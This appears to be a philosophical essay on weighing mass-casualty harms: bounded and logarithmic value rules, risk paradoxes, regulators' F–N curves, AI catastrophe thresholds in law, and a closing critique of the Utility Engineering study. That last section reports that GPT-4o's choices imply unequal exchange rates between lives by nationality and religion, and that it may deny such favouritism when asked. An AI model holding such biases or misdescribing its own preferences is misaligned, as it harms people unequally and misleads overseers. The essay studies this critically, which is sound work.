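Such an M always exists because the total badness of barely bad lives has no limit. Someone could avoid this case by refusing to add up mild harms. That would remove the repugnant part of the implication but not the fanatical part, because tiny chances of enough severe torture would still dominate.

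If the limit on badness is larger than the limit on goodness, a large and varied enough population of suffering lives would be so bad that no amount of good could compensate for it. MacAskill is unsure whether this counts against the view. Equal limits avoid this implication, but they imply that the worst possible world is only as bad as the best possible world is good. In both cases, it remains a problem that additional suffering can count for very little.

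MacAskill also asks whether variety makes suffering worse. In Diverse Hell, Satan gives a vast number of people different forms of torture. In Uniform Hell, the same number of people are exact copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. His intuition is that Diverse Hell is worse, but he finds this less clear than the case of joyful worlds. Traditional depictions of hell usually contain many kinds of torment, but often because each punishment has to fit a sin. In other stories the repetition is part of the horror, as when Sisyphus pushes his boulder up the hill forever.

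The judgment about Diverse Hell is also hard to accept because there is more total suffering in Uniform Hell, where everyone suffers as much as the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. To rank Diverse Hell as worse, we must think that the variety of the tortures matters more than how much the victims suffer. Someone who values variety can say that a joyful world without some wonderful experience is missing something, but it is much less natural to say that a world of torture is better because it lacks some kind of torture.

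### A paradox for any theory of risk

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the dilemma also arises without the expected-value rule. In their opening example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and almost certainly dies that night.

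The same sequence works for harms. Start with one person who will certainly suffer torture. At each step, multiply the number of victims by ten and reduce the probability by 0.1%. Each prospect seems worse than the last. If so, and if "worse than" is transitive, a practically nonexistent risk at the end is worse than the certain torture at the start. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must have one of three properties:

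| Property | What it implies about harms |
|---|---|
| Recklessness | Any certain harm is better than an arbitrarily tiny chance of some vastly larger one |
| Timidity | At some point, no increase in the harm can outweigh a tiny decrease in its probability |
| Non-transitivity | X can be worse than Y, and Y worse than Z, without X being worse than Z |

Under expected value theory, a valuation is reckless if it has no limit and timid if it has one. With V = n/(n+10), where n is the number of victims, the prospects in the torture sequence stop getting worse at ten thousand victims, because a 99.6% chance of ten thousand tortures counts as slightly worse than a 99.5% chance of a hundred thousand. With 10³⁶ in place of the 10 in the formula, they stop getting worse at 10³⁹ victims.

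MacAskill defends stopping at some point in the sequence of happy outcomes. He argues that eventually welfare can grow tenfold only by adding near-duplicates of lives that already exist in abundance, so the gain is no longer worth the risk. This gives supporters of the Saturation View a principled place to stop. The corresponding argument for harms, that the extra torture victims are too similar to earlier ones to justify a tiny increase in risk, will convince far fewer people.

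Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is especially implausible for harms because it leads to extreme risk-seeking. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people suffer. On heads, plan A leads to 10¹⁰ victims and plan B to 10⁸⁰. On tails, there is one victim, who suffers for an hour and a second under A and an hour under B. If 10¹⁰ victims are close enough to the limit on how bad things can get, plan B is better, because preventing one second of misery on tails matters more than the extra victims on heads.

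Putting a limit on value also fails to rule out long shots. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was wonderful but can't entirely exclude a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the historians are right, the world is already near the upper limit of value, so benefiting everyone alive would improve it very little. A bounded theory can therefore favour an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone alive if it isn't. MacAskill's agent makes a similar mistake when it ignores the universe full of suffering because its choice could make much difference only in the empty one.

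Those who accept recklessness have other problems. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and 2ⁿ people die if this takes n tosses. Each possible number of deaths contributes 1 to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. An additive agent would prefer any fixed number of deaths to this gamble, including whatever number the gamble turns out to produce. Beckstead and Thomas construct similar gambles for reckless theories that don't use expected value.

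Reckless agents also tend to become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite harm is worse than any certain finite harm, the same chance of an infinite harm must be at least as bad. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite rewards are impossible, but who could keep spending nearly all their resources searching for them instead of building a utopia. They note that the practical difference may be smaller today, because helping civilisation survive and flourish might be the best policy for both finite and infinite stakes. Even so, a reckless agent's main reason to avoid smoking would be the chance of living until someone discovers a route to infinite value.

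A defender of recklessness can answer that nobody has reliable intuitions about such numbers. In real life, people rightly suspect fraud or error when they hear of a tiny chance of an enormous harm, and they may find it hard to set that suspicion aside when thinking about an idealised case. This is a serious reply, similar to the additive theorist's answer about dust specks, but it helps less with the coin gamble, where the objection is that the agent's preferences are inconsistent.

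### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could set no limit on how bad outcomes can be, but ignore outcomes that are too improbable. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, and name Smith and Monton as recent defenders. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled basis for the cut-off, arguing that some probabilities are small enough to violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory. Its author concedes that the cut-off is still somewhat arbitrary.

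The simplest rule for ignoring unlikely outcomes fails because its results depend on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose the agent ignores any outcome less likely than one in a million. A dam has a 50% chance of collapsing, which would kill between 1 and 10,000,000 people, with every number equally likely. Each exact number of deaths then has a probability of one in 20 million, so the agent would ignore them all and leave the dam unrepaired.

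Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the chance of something at least that bad, or at least that good, is below the threshold. In the dam case, the agent would ignore only the twenty or so highest possible death tolls and would still repair the dam.

Under this version, a chance of 10⁸⁰ deaths that falls just below the threshold would, strangely, count for less than a chance of one death that falls just above it. Above the threshold, the theory is still reckless in practice. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any certain finite harm, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough harm is worse, even though that chance is hardly higher than one just below the threshold.

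A special attitude to risk can keep improbable harms from counting for arbitrarily much only if it in effect ignores small probabilities of harm. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a harm of size u that occurs with probability p, where nothing happens otherwise, counts for (1 − r(1 − p)) × u. The function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. As long as the weight 1 − r(1 − p) is above zero, a large enough u makes the product arbitrarily large. To prevent this, the weight must be zero or infinitesimally small when p is small.

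### When the agent is unsure which view is right

Even an agent that thinks a limit is probably correct may end up behaving as if there were none. Some philosophers argue that we should treat uncertainty about values in the same way as uncertainty about facts. Suppose the agent's overall preferences follow expected utility, as does each theory it takes seriously, and that it prefers one option to another whenever every theory rates it at least as highly and some theory rates it higher. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to show that its utility function must then be

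u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where each uᵢ is the utility function of one theory and each weight αᵢ is positive. If any of the theories is unbounded, u is generally unbounded too, and the agent is reckless.

Suppose an agent gives 99% weight to a bounded rule, which caps disvalue at that of a million deaths, and 1% to the additive rule. Suppose also that the two rules agree about how bad a single death is. In a catastrophe with more than about a hundred million deaths, the additive rule would contribute more to the agent's assessment than the bounded rule, even though the agent thinks the bounded rule is almost certainly correct. As the possible number of victims grows, the bounded rule soon makes hardly any difference.

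Beckstead and Thomas see this as a possible objection to this way of treating moral uncertainty. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. An agent that did so would ignore the mugger while it was 51% confident in a limit, but would hand over the money if that confidence fell to 49% and it was 51% confident in the additive rule.

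## How each rule handles the scale of mass-casualty risk

An agent unsure whether disvalue has a limit needs to know how much the answer matters for disasters of realistic size. A chemical explosion might kill a thousand people, and a pandemic a million. At the extreme, a war or an engineered disease might kill all 8 billion people now alive. The table applies four rules to these events, counting only the deaths in the event itself.

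| Deaths | V = n | V = ln(1+n) | V = n/(n+10⁶) | V = n/(n+10¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.000999 | 0.000000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.500 | 0.000001 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 22.8 | 0.9999 | 0.00794 |
| Ratio of the three | 1 : 1,000 : 8 million | 1 : 2.0 : 3.3 | 1 : 500 : 1,000 | 1 : 1,000 : 7.9 million |
| Chance of 8 billion deaths that is as bad as 1,000 certain deaths | 1 in 8 million | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 7.9 million |

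An agent that measured harm by the logarithm of the number of deaths would accept a 30% chance of human extinction to prevent a thousand certain deaths. That choice seems very hard to defend. The agent would make it because, on a logarithmic scale, the step from a thousand deaths to a million is about as large as the step from a million to a billion.

The rule n/(n+10⁶) works better for ordinary accidents, because it stays within 1% of an additive rule up to ten thousand deaths. But under this rule, extinction is only twice as bad as a million deaths, so the agent would prefer a 49% chance of extinction to a million certain deaths. If the scale is 10¹² instead, soft saturation is nearly linear all the way to extinction, and the disvalue of extinction falls less than 1% short of the additive figure.

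Here, limited aggregation and rules that count exact copies once both give the same ratios as V = n. In the joint-information example with a million shared bits, the ratios are 1 : 92 : 727,000.

### Which deaths the number includes

The formula V = ln(1+n) does not specify which deaths to include in n. Under the additive rule, this doesn't affect the weight of an additional death, but under the logarithmic rule, an additional death adds much less to V if n already includes many others.

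About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, and roughly 100 billion have died in all of history. If n includes past deaths, the disvalue of a new event is how much it raises the logarithm.

| What n counts | Ratio for 1,000, 1 million and 8 billion deaths | Chance of 8 billion deaths that is as bad as 1,000 certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in this event | 1 : 2.0 : 3.3 | 30% |
| All deaths in the same year | 1 : 992 : 294,000 | 1 in 294,000 |
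| All deaths in history | 1 : 1,000 : 7.7 million | 1 in 7.7 million |

If the background includes all of history, n new deaths add about ln(1 + n/10¹¹), which is almost exactly n/10¹¹ unless n is in the billions. So the agent that seemed recklessly tolerant of extinction now behaves almost like an additive one.

However, counting all of history can distort comparisons between types of harm. The deaths of all 8 billion people would add only 0.077, while the first death in history added 0.69. This makes no difference when the agent compares deaths with other deaths. But suppose each type of harm has its own logarithm, and somebody suffers a new type that is as grave as death. The first instance adds 0.69, so the agent would count it as nine times as bad as human extinction.

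Applying the logarithm separately to each incident avoids that result, but the total then depends on how the deaths are grouped, as it does when a limit applies to each act. A thousand deaths have a disvalue of 6.9 in one accident and 693 in a thousand separate accidents. The same deaths can often be described as either one incident or several. A pandemic that kills a million people has a disvalue of 13.8 as a single event, but about 1,700 as two hundred national epidemics that each kill 5,000.

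Counting by calendar year is no less arbitrary. Two explosions that each kill a thousand people would have a disvalue of 7.6 if both happened in December, but 13.8 if the second happened in January. (This ignores all other deaths in those years.) A defender of the logarithm has to choose some boundary, and all of human history is probably the least arbitrary one.

### How people respond to numbers of victims

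Concave curves describe many people's reactions to large numbers better than straight lines do. Psychologists and economists call this pattern scope insensitivity. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people how much they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

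The survey used contingent valuation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a way to estimate the value people place on goods simply because those goods exist. Critics of the method treat the bird result as evidence that such answers are not real valuations. The result is weaker evidence about how bad people think the deaths are, because each person saw only one of the three numbers and the questionnaires described even the largest as a small share of all the birds. Respondents may also have been naming a reasonable donation to a good cause.

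In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) report three studies testing for what they call psychophysical numbing, a tendency to value saving a fixed number of human lives less when more lives are at risk.

- In the first study, 54 students rated aid programmes, including two that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees with clean water. On a scale from −6 to 6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees over a jobs or transport programme, the average was 0.45 for a camp of 11,000 people and −0.20 for a camp of 250,000. When the researchers asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% preferred the larger camp.
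- In the second, 162 students considered sending a plane whose equipment would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane in 93% of the small-camp cases and 59% of the large-camp cases. (The averages leave out students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.)
- In the third, 165 students said how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% demanded more lives when the disease was deadlier. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000.

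A logarithm would produce a similar pattern, because it makes halving any death toll worth about the same. But the students may have judged proportions only because proportions were easy to judge. When the same 165 students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, only about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved, and most ranked them by the number. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also cite an experiment on wars in which the perceived size of a death toll grew as its 0.32 power, so a toll a thousand times as large seemed only about nine times as large. When the researchers described the same wars in deaths per day, the power rose to 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to the deaths per day.

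*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated and extended this work. The FLoRA Replication Atlas entry for *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997) reports that three attempts to repeat the first study failed and found the opposite effect, and it classes the overall outcome as mixed. The refugee-camp result is therefore weak evidence for any claim about how people value lives in general.

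In *Distributions of observed death tolls govern sensitivity to human fatalities*, Olivola and Sagara (2009) explain diminishing sensitivity by proposing that people compare a death toll with others from memory and react to its rank, which requires no fixed scale for deaths. Small disasters are common and huge ones are rare, so the reaction levels off as the toll rises. Suppose someone remembers ten events, which killed 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 12, 40, 200, 3,000 and 100,000 people. A toll of 10 is higher than five of them, 100 is higher than seven, and 1,000 is higher than eight.

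The theory predicts that people who often hear about mass deaths will distinguish better between large tolls. In the British Academy Review (2010), Olivola reports that respondents in Japan and the United States showed more diminishing sensitivity than respondents in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common. Olivola and Sagara also changed people's choices between risky and certain outcomes by first showing them different death tolls. If the theory is right, this diminishing sensitivity reflects the disasters people remember, and it gives little support to the view that the thousandth death matters less than the first.

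People can also respond strongly to numbers that should not guide their decisions. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* reports that donations after natural disasters depended on how many people had died but not on how many survivors needed help, though only survivors could benefit from the aid.

### Choices between rare large accidents and frequent small ones

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, review studies that ask people to choose between risks to the lives of others. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first has more spread-out possible death tolls. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk, and catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the more spread-out one. An agent that follows expected value is catastrophe-averse only if V is convex, meaning that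 each further death adds more to V than the last, and catastrophe-accepting only if V is concave.

Of the 19 sets of results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion, and three are mixed. For example, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that disutility is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, which makes six deaths about 4.5 times as bad as one.

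Officials do not always share the public's attitudes. Twenty-two senior French administrators showed strong catastrophe aversion, although Rheinberger and Treich warn that the administrators were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about other constraints. In a Swedish survey on traffic safety, about 40% of public administrators preferred preventing large accidents, about 40% preferred preventing small ones, and the rest had no preference.

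The wording of a question can also reverse which option most people choose. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would certainly leave 400 dead, and the other had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. In a later version that mentioned both, 43% chose the certain result. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo studied choices between probably rescuing a few people and possibly rescuing more, and found large differences between respondents, so no single curve represents what people think.

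### F–N curves and the Dutch criterion

Safety regulators in several European countries use rules that are either neutral about the size of an accident or weigh large accidents more heavily. They usually express these rules on an F–N diagram, which plots F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N on logarithmic scales. The regulator draws a straight line across the diagram, and an installation fails if any part of its curve lies above the line.

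A line with a slope of −1 allows accidents with ten times as many deaths to happen one-tenth as often. A steeper line requires them to be rarer than that, which is called catastrophe aversion. The Dutch guideline for hazardous installations has been a frequency of 10⁻³/N² a year for accidents with N or more deaths, which gives a slope of −2.

| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, Dutch guideline |
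|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Under the Dutch line, an accident that kills a hundred times as many people is in effect ten thousand times as bad. An agent that applied V = n² to the three disasters in the first table would accept at most a one-in-64-trillion chance of extinction to prevent a thousand certain deaths.

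Some regulators have measured the spread of outcomes directly. One rule that Rheinberger and Treich describe adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected number of deaths and compares the total with a limit. Suppose a thousand people each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 whether they would all die together or their risks are independent. The standard deviation is 1 if they would all die together, but about 0.03 if the risks are independent. Under this rule, the shared risk would therefore count as about 30 times as serious.

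Regulators often cite public opinion to justify such weightings. In 1975 the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Most studies in Rheinberger and Treich's review suggest the opposite.

A better defence is that deaths that happen together have further effects. The American president and vice president travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. If each flight has a probability p of crashing, travelling separately reduces the chance that both die from p to p², although it nearly doubles the chance that at least one dies. But other effects can favour travelling together. Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. If they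 fly separately, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, either all of them will die or all will survive, so none of them will be bereaved.

These examples describe effects on governments and families after the deaths, so they do not show that V itself is convex. A regulator can count the harm from overwhelmed hospitals or lost institutions directly, without treating each victim's death as worse because others died too.

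F–N lines also fail as measures of expected disvalue. Evans and Verlander showed that they work like a minimax rule, which judges an installation only by the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. For example, a chemical plant, Plant A, would fail the Dutch guideline if its only possible accident would kill ten people and had a frequency of 1.1 in 100,000 a year. Plant B would pass if it could have accidents with 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths and its curve was 1% below the line at each number. But if V = n², as the slope of the line suggests, Plant B has about 2.7 times the expected disvalue of Plant A.

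### Equal risks and fewer catastrophes

A regulator who wants to avoid catastrophes may also want to share risks fairly. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that these aims conflict when individual risks are independent. Suppose one person has a probability p of dying and another has a smaller probability q. The chance that both die is pq. Moving a little risk from the first person to the second, so that their risks become more equal, leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged but raises pq. Because the expected number is the same, the chance that neither dies must rise by the same amount, so the number of deaths varies more when the risks are more equal.

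In the extreme case, one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. If each instead has an independent 50% chance of dying, there is a one-in-four chance that both die. A catastrophe-averse agent that cares only about the number of deaths must therefore prefer the certain death of one person.

Many people would put fairness first. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to imagine a health officer with too little serum for 100 islanders. The officer could give everyone a low dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give all the serum to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Ten people would die on average under either plan. All but one respondent chose the equal doses, and their answers about which plan was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

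Rheinberger and Treich list this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses produce a wider spread of possible death tolls. But the difference in spread is tiny, with a variance of 9.0 for equal doses and 8.75 for unequal ones. The respondents were surely reacting to the unequal treatment of northerners and southerners. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether V is concave, and a worry about singling people out may also have influenced other answers in the review.

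Keeney's theorem shows that when risks are independent, aversion to large death tolls is a reason to concentrate danger on fewer people. A convex V therefore can't be justified simply by presenting it as the fair or cautious option. The theorem doesn't apply when risks are strongly linked, as they are for people in the same aircraft, and it doesn't show that a regulator should stop caring about catastrophes or fairness.

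Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids the conflict by ignoring both the spread and the distribution of risk. It multiplies the expected number of deaths by a value per statistical life, which was about $8 million at the United States Environmental Protection Agency when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. This is the additive rule in monetary form. Cass Sunstein objects to it with three problems that the government could solve at the same cost:

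- 200 people will certainly die.
- There is a 50% chance that 400 people will die.
- There is a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die.

Each problem has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Applying ln(1+n) to each event gives the certain deaths a disvalue of 5.3, the coin flip 3.0 and the catastrophe only 0.00002. Sunstein would give priority to the catastrophe, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. That is plausible if the country could not survive such a loss.

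### When everyone dies

Parfit ends *Reasons and Persons* with the most extreme loss of this kind. He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expects most people to think the opposite. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction would destroy almost all of human history.

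The table assumes a population of 8 billion and splits the total loss from extinction into the part due to the first 99% of deaths and the part due to the last 1%. The final row counts each death as the loss of one whole life and assumes that 10¹⁷ people will live in the future if anyone survives.

| What the rule measures | Loss from killing 99% | Further loss from killing the last 1% |
|---|---|---|
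| Deaths, with V = n | 99% | 1% |
| Deaths, with V = ln(1+n) | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Deaths, with V = n² | 98% | 2% |
| Survivors, with value ln(1 + number of survivors) | 20% | 80% |
| All lives from now on, added up | Less than 0.00001% | More than 99.99999% |

A rule based only on the number of deaths can hardly express Parfit's judgment. Even under the quadratic rule, the last 80 million deaths account for only 2% of the loss. For a rule of the form nᵅ to give those deaths more weight than all the earlier ones combined, α would have to be at least 69.

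Applying the logarithm to the number of survivors reverses the result. Killing 99% of 8 billion people leaves 80 million, which is a moderate fall on a logarithmic scale, while killing the rest removes all the remaining value. If value is concave in the number of survivors, disvalue is convex in the number of deaths, so each further death is worse than the one before and the agent is catastrophe averse. This doesn't support the Dutch guideline, though. With 8 billion people alive, the curve is almost straight at the scale of an industrial accident, so a thousand deaths are almost exactly a hundred times as bad as ten.

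Parfit's own reason concerns the people who would otherwise live in the future. Total utilitarianism can account for it directly by counting their welfare. Under a critical-level rule, extinction is worse for this reason only if enough future lives would be above the critical level. Voorhoeve's rule has no obvious place for people who will never exist, because nobody has a claim to help on their behalf if the agent lets humanity die out. Someone who relies only on claims to help could still think the survivors lose a great deal, including any hope that their projects will continue, but would have trouble agreeing that the last 1% of deaths makes *very much* the greater difference.

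Bounded rules can express the judgment if their limit is high enough. Suppose N similar good lives, past and future, have a total value of N/(N+K), and 10¹¹ people have lived so far. If K is 10¹², past lives have a value of 0.09, and future lives could add up to 0.91. If K is a million, past lives already have a value of 0.99999, so future lives can add only 0.00001. The Saturation View would give the future more value if later people had new kinds of experience. Even so, a supporter who sets K low must accept that billions more years of familiar human happiness would be worth almost nothing.

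### Single thresholds in law and company policy

Recent rules on advanced AI mostly set a single casualty threshold above which a risk counts as catastrophic. California's SB 53 regulates developers of the most capable models. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident involving certain kinds of model behaviour. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

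New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. Its original version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law covers risks of harming more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that New York and California now use the same definition. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

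The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 500 people could therefore be a catastrophe under both state laws but not severe harm under the framework. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the gravest risks receive enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

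A threshold is useful for deciding who must do what. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state can enforce that duty without deciding whether a million deaths are a thousand times as bad as a thousand. The threshold also separates disasters from the far more common incidents that harm a few people.

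The legal definition treats all disasters above its threshold alike. If it were used as a measure of disvalue, V would be 0 for up to 50 victims and 1 for any larger number, whether 51 people die or 8 billion. Deaths and serious injuries would count equally. Two separate incidents with 40 victims each would both have a V of 0, while a single incident with 80 would have a V of 1, so the measure would also depend on what counts as one incident.

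The dollar figures don't provide an exchange rate between money and casualties either. Dividing $1 billion by 50 victims gives $20 million each, more than twice the $8 million value per statistical life, and some of those victims would be injured rather than killed. Either condition is enough to bring a risk within the law, but the definition doesn't imply that the two are equally bad.

A developer that tried only to make a mass-casualty incident less likely could make a terrible choice. Suppose it can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would eliminate a 2% chance of an incident that kills 60 people, and the second would eliminate a 1% chance of human extinction. The developer would choose the first because it reduces the chance of a mass-casualty incident more, even though it prevents 1.2 deaths on average and the second prevents 80 million.

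Extra thresholds would help only if the developer also decided how much weight to give each one. With thresholds at 50, 50,000 and 50 million deaths, and equal weight for crossing each, extinction would count as three times as bad as 60 deaths. The developer would then choose the safeguard against extinction, because a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by 3, outweighs a 2% chance of 60 deaths. But each threshold is 1,000 times the last, so weighting them equally produces a roughly logarithmic scale, and the developer would choose to prevent the smaller incident instead if its chance were 4%.

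## How language models respond to the number of people harmed

Researchers have begun to study how language models rank outcomes with different numbers of victims by giving the models choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models this way and found that a logarithm often describes how a model values growing quantities of a good. This result resembles the logarithmic rule for deaths, but it is weaker evidence about repeated harms than the resemblance suggests.

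### Forced choices and fitted utilities

In each question, the researchers gave a model two short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which it preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

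P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The method does not need every possible comparison. A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, and the researchers used 8,965.

The utilities fitted to the choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, correctly predicted 92% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o's answers therefore follow a fairly consistent ranking, at least for short hypothetical questions. More capable models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

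### A logarithm for quantities

For outcomes of the form "N units of X", Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

Here b is the utility of one unit, and a determines how quickly utility rises with quantity. Every tenfold increase in quantity adds 2.3 × a to utility.

They report that this curve often fits very well. The plot illustrating the fit shows GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of well-being, from about a tenth of a year of healthy life to ten years. The beneficiaries include Beyoncé, Vladimir Putin, a middle-class American and GPT-4o itself. The curves therefore show how utility changes with the size of one individual's gain, not with the number of individuals who gain. An additive theorist can accept that the tenth extra year adds less to someone's welfare than the first, and still insist that the same gain for ten people is worth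 ten times as much as for one.

The researchers also used the curve for numbers of lives. Before calculating exchange rates, they dropped any good for which the curve's mean squared error was above 0.05. That makes sense for the calculation, but the remaining goods can't be used to estimate how often the logarithm fits poorly.

A deeper problem with inferring values from choice frequencies is that agents with different values can make the same choice equally often. Suppose one agent values saving N lives at N, but judges each number with a random error whose standard deviation is 40% of N. Another agent values saving N lives at ln(N), and its error is the same size for every number. If the second error is set to the right size, both agents prefer saving 200 lives to saving 100 equally often.

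| Choice | Additive agent picks the larger number | Logarithmic agent picks the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or 200 lives | 87% | 87% |
| 1,000 or 2,000 lives | 87% | 87% |
| 100 or 1,000 lives | 98.7% | Over 99.9% |

With 20 answers per question, the additive agent would pick 1,000 lives over 100 every time in about 78% of experiments, so the two agents would be hard to tell apart. Comparing the same numbers of lives with many unrelated outcomes would narrow the possibilities. Even then, the gaps between fitted utilities depend on how reliably an agent distinguishes two outcomes, which may not match how much better one outcome is.

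### Exchange rates between lives

The fitted curves also imply how many units of one good are worth as much as a given amount of another. If two goods i and j have the same slope a, equal utility requires

Nᵢ / Nⱼ = exp( (bⱼ − bᵢ) / a )

On this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

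These ratios depend on how weakly the model responds to numbers as well as on how much it favours one country over another, so they aren't necessarily evidence of extreme favouritism. When the slope in the formula is small, a small difference in utility between countries produces a large exchange rate. In the table, one life in country j is assumed to have 0.2 more utility than one life in country i.

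| Slope a | Utility gained by saving ten times as many people | Lives in country i worth one life in country j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 55 |

The preference between the countries is the same in every row. An agent that was barely sensitive to the number of lives would have enormous exchange rates even if it favoured one country only slightly. This would still be a defect, because a slight preference would outweigh dozens of lives, but the remedy might be to make the agent more sensitive to numbers.

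### News about the world or a choice between victims

The wording of the question could also explain both the exchange rates and the curves. The prompt describes the two options as observations about the world, then includes the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" A model could reasonably treat this as a question about which piece of news is better.

If doctors save a hundred people from cholera in Yemen, where the disease is common, that is simply good news. The same news from Norway would also suggest a serious outbreak there. Someone who valued every life equally could therefore prefer the news from Yemen without being willing to let a Norwegian die to save a Yemeni.

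The number of people saved can also be evidence of how many others were harmed. We learn little about how far a disease has spread from news that doctors have saved ten people from it, but news that they have saved a million suggests an epidemic that has probably killed many others. The value of the news could therefore level off as the number rises, even for an agent that counts every life in full.

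The prompt also leaves open whether both things could happen. Preferring to hear that a hundred people in Pakistan have survived does not imply that a hundred Americans will die. A better test would describe two groups in danger, state that a rescuer can reach only one, and ask which the rescuer should save.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem: each model has its own assumptions about the current state of the world, so a model that believed cancer was already cured might place little value on news of a cure. They report little distortion in practice, but think giving every model the same starting assumptions would strengthen comparisons between models. That would not remove the problem within one model, because news from Norway and news from Yemen would still have different implications.

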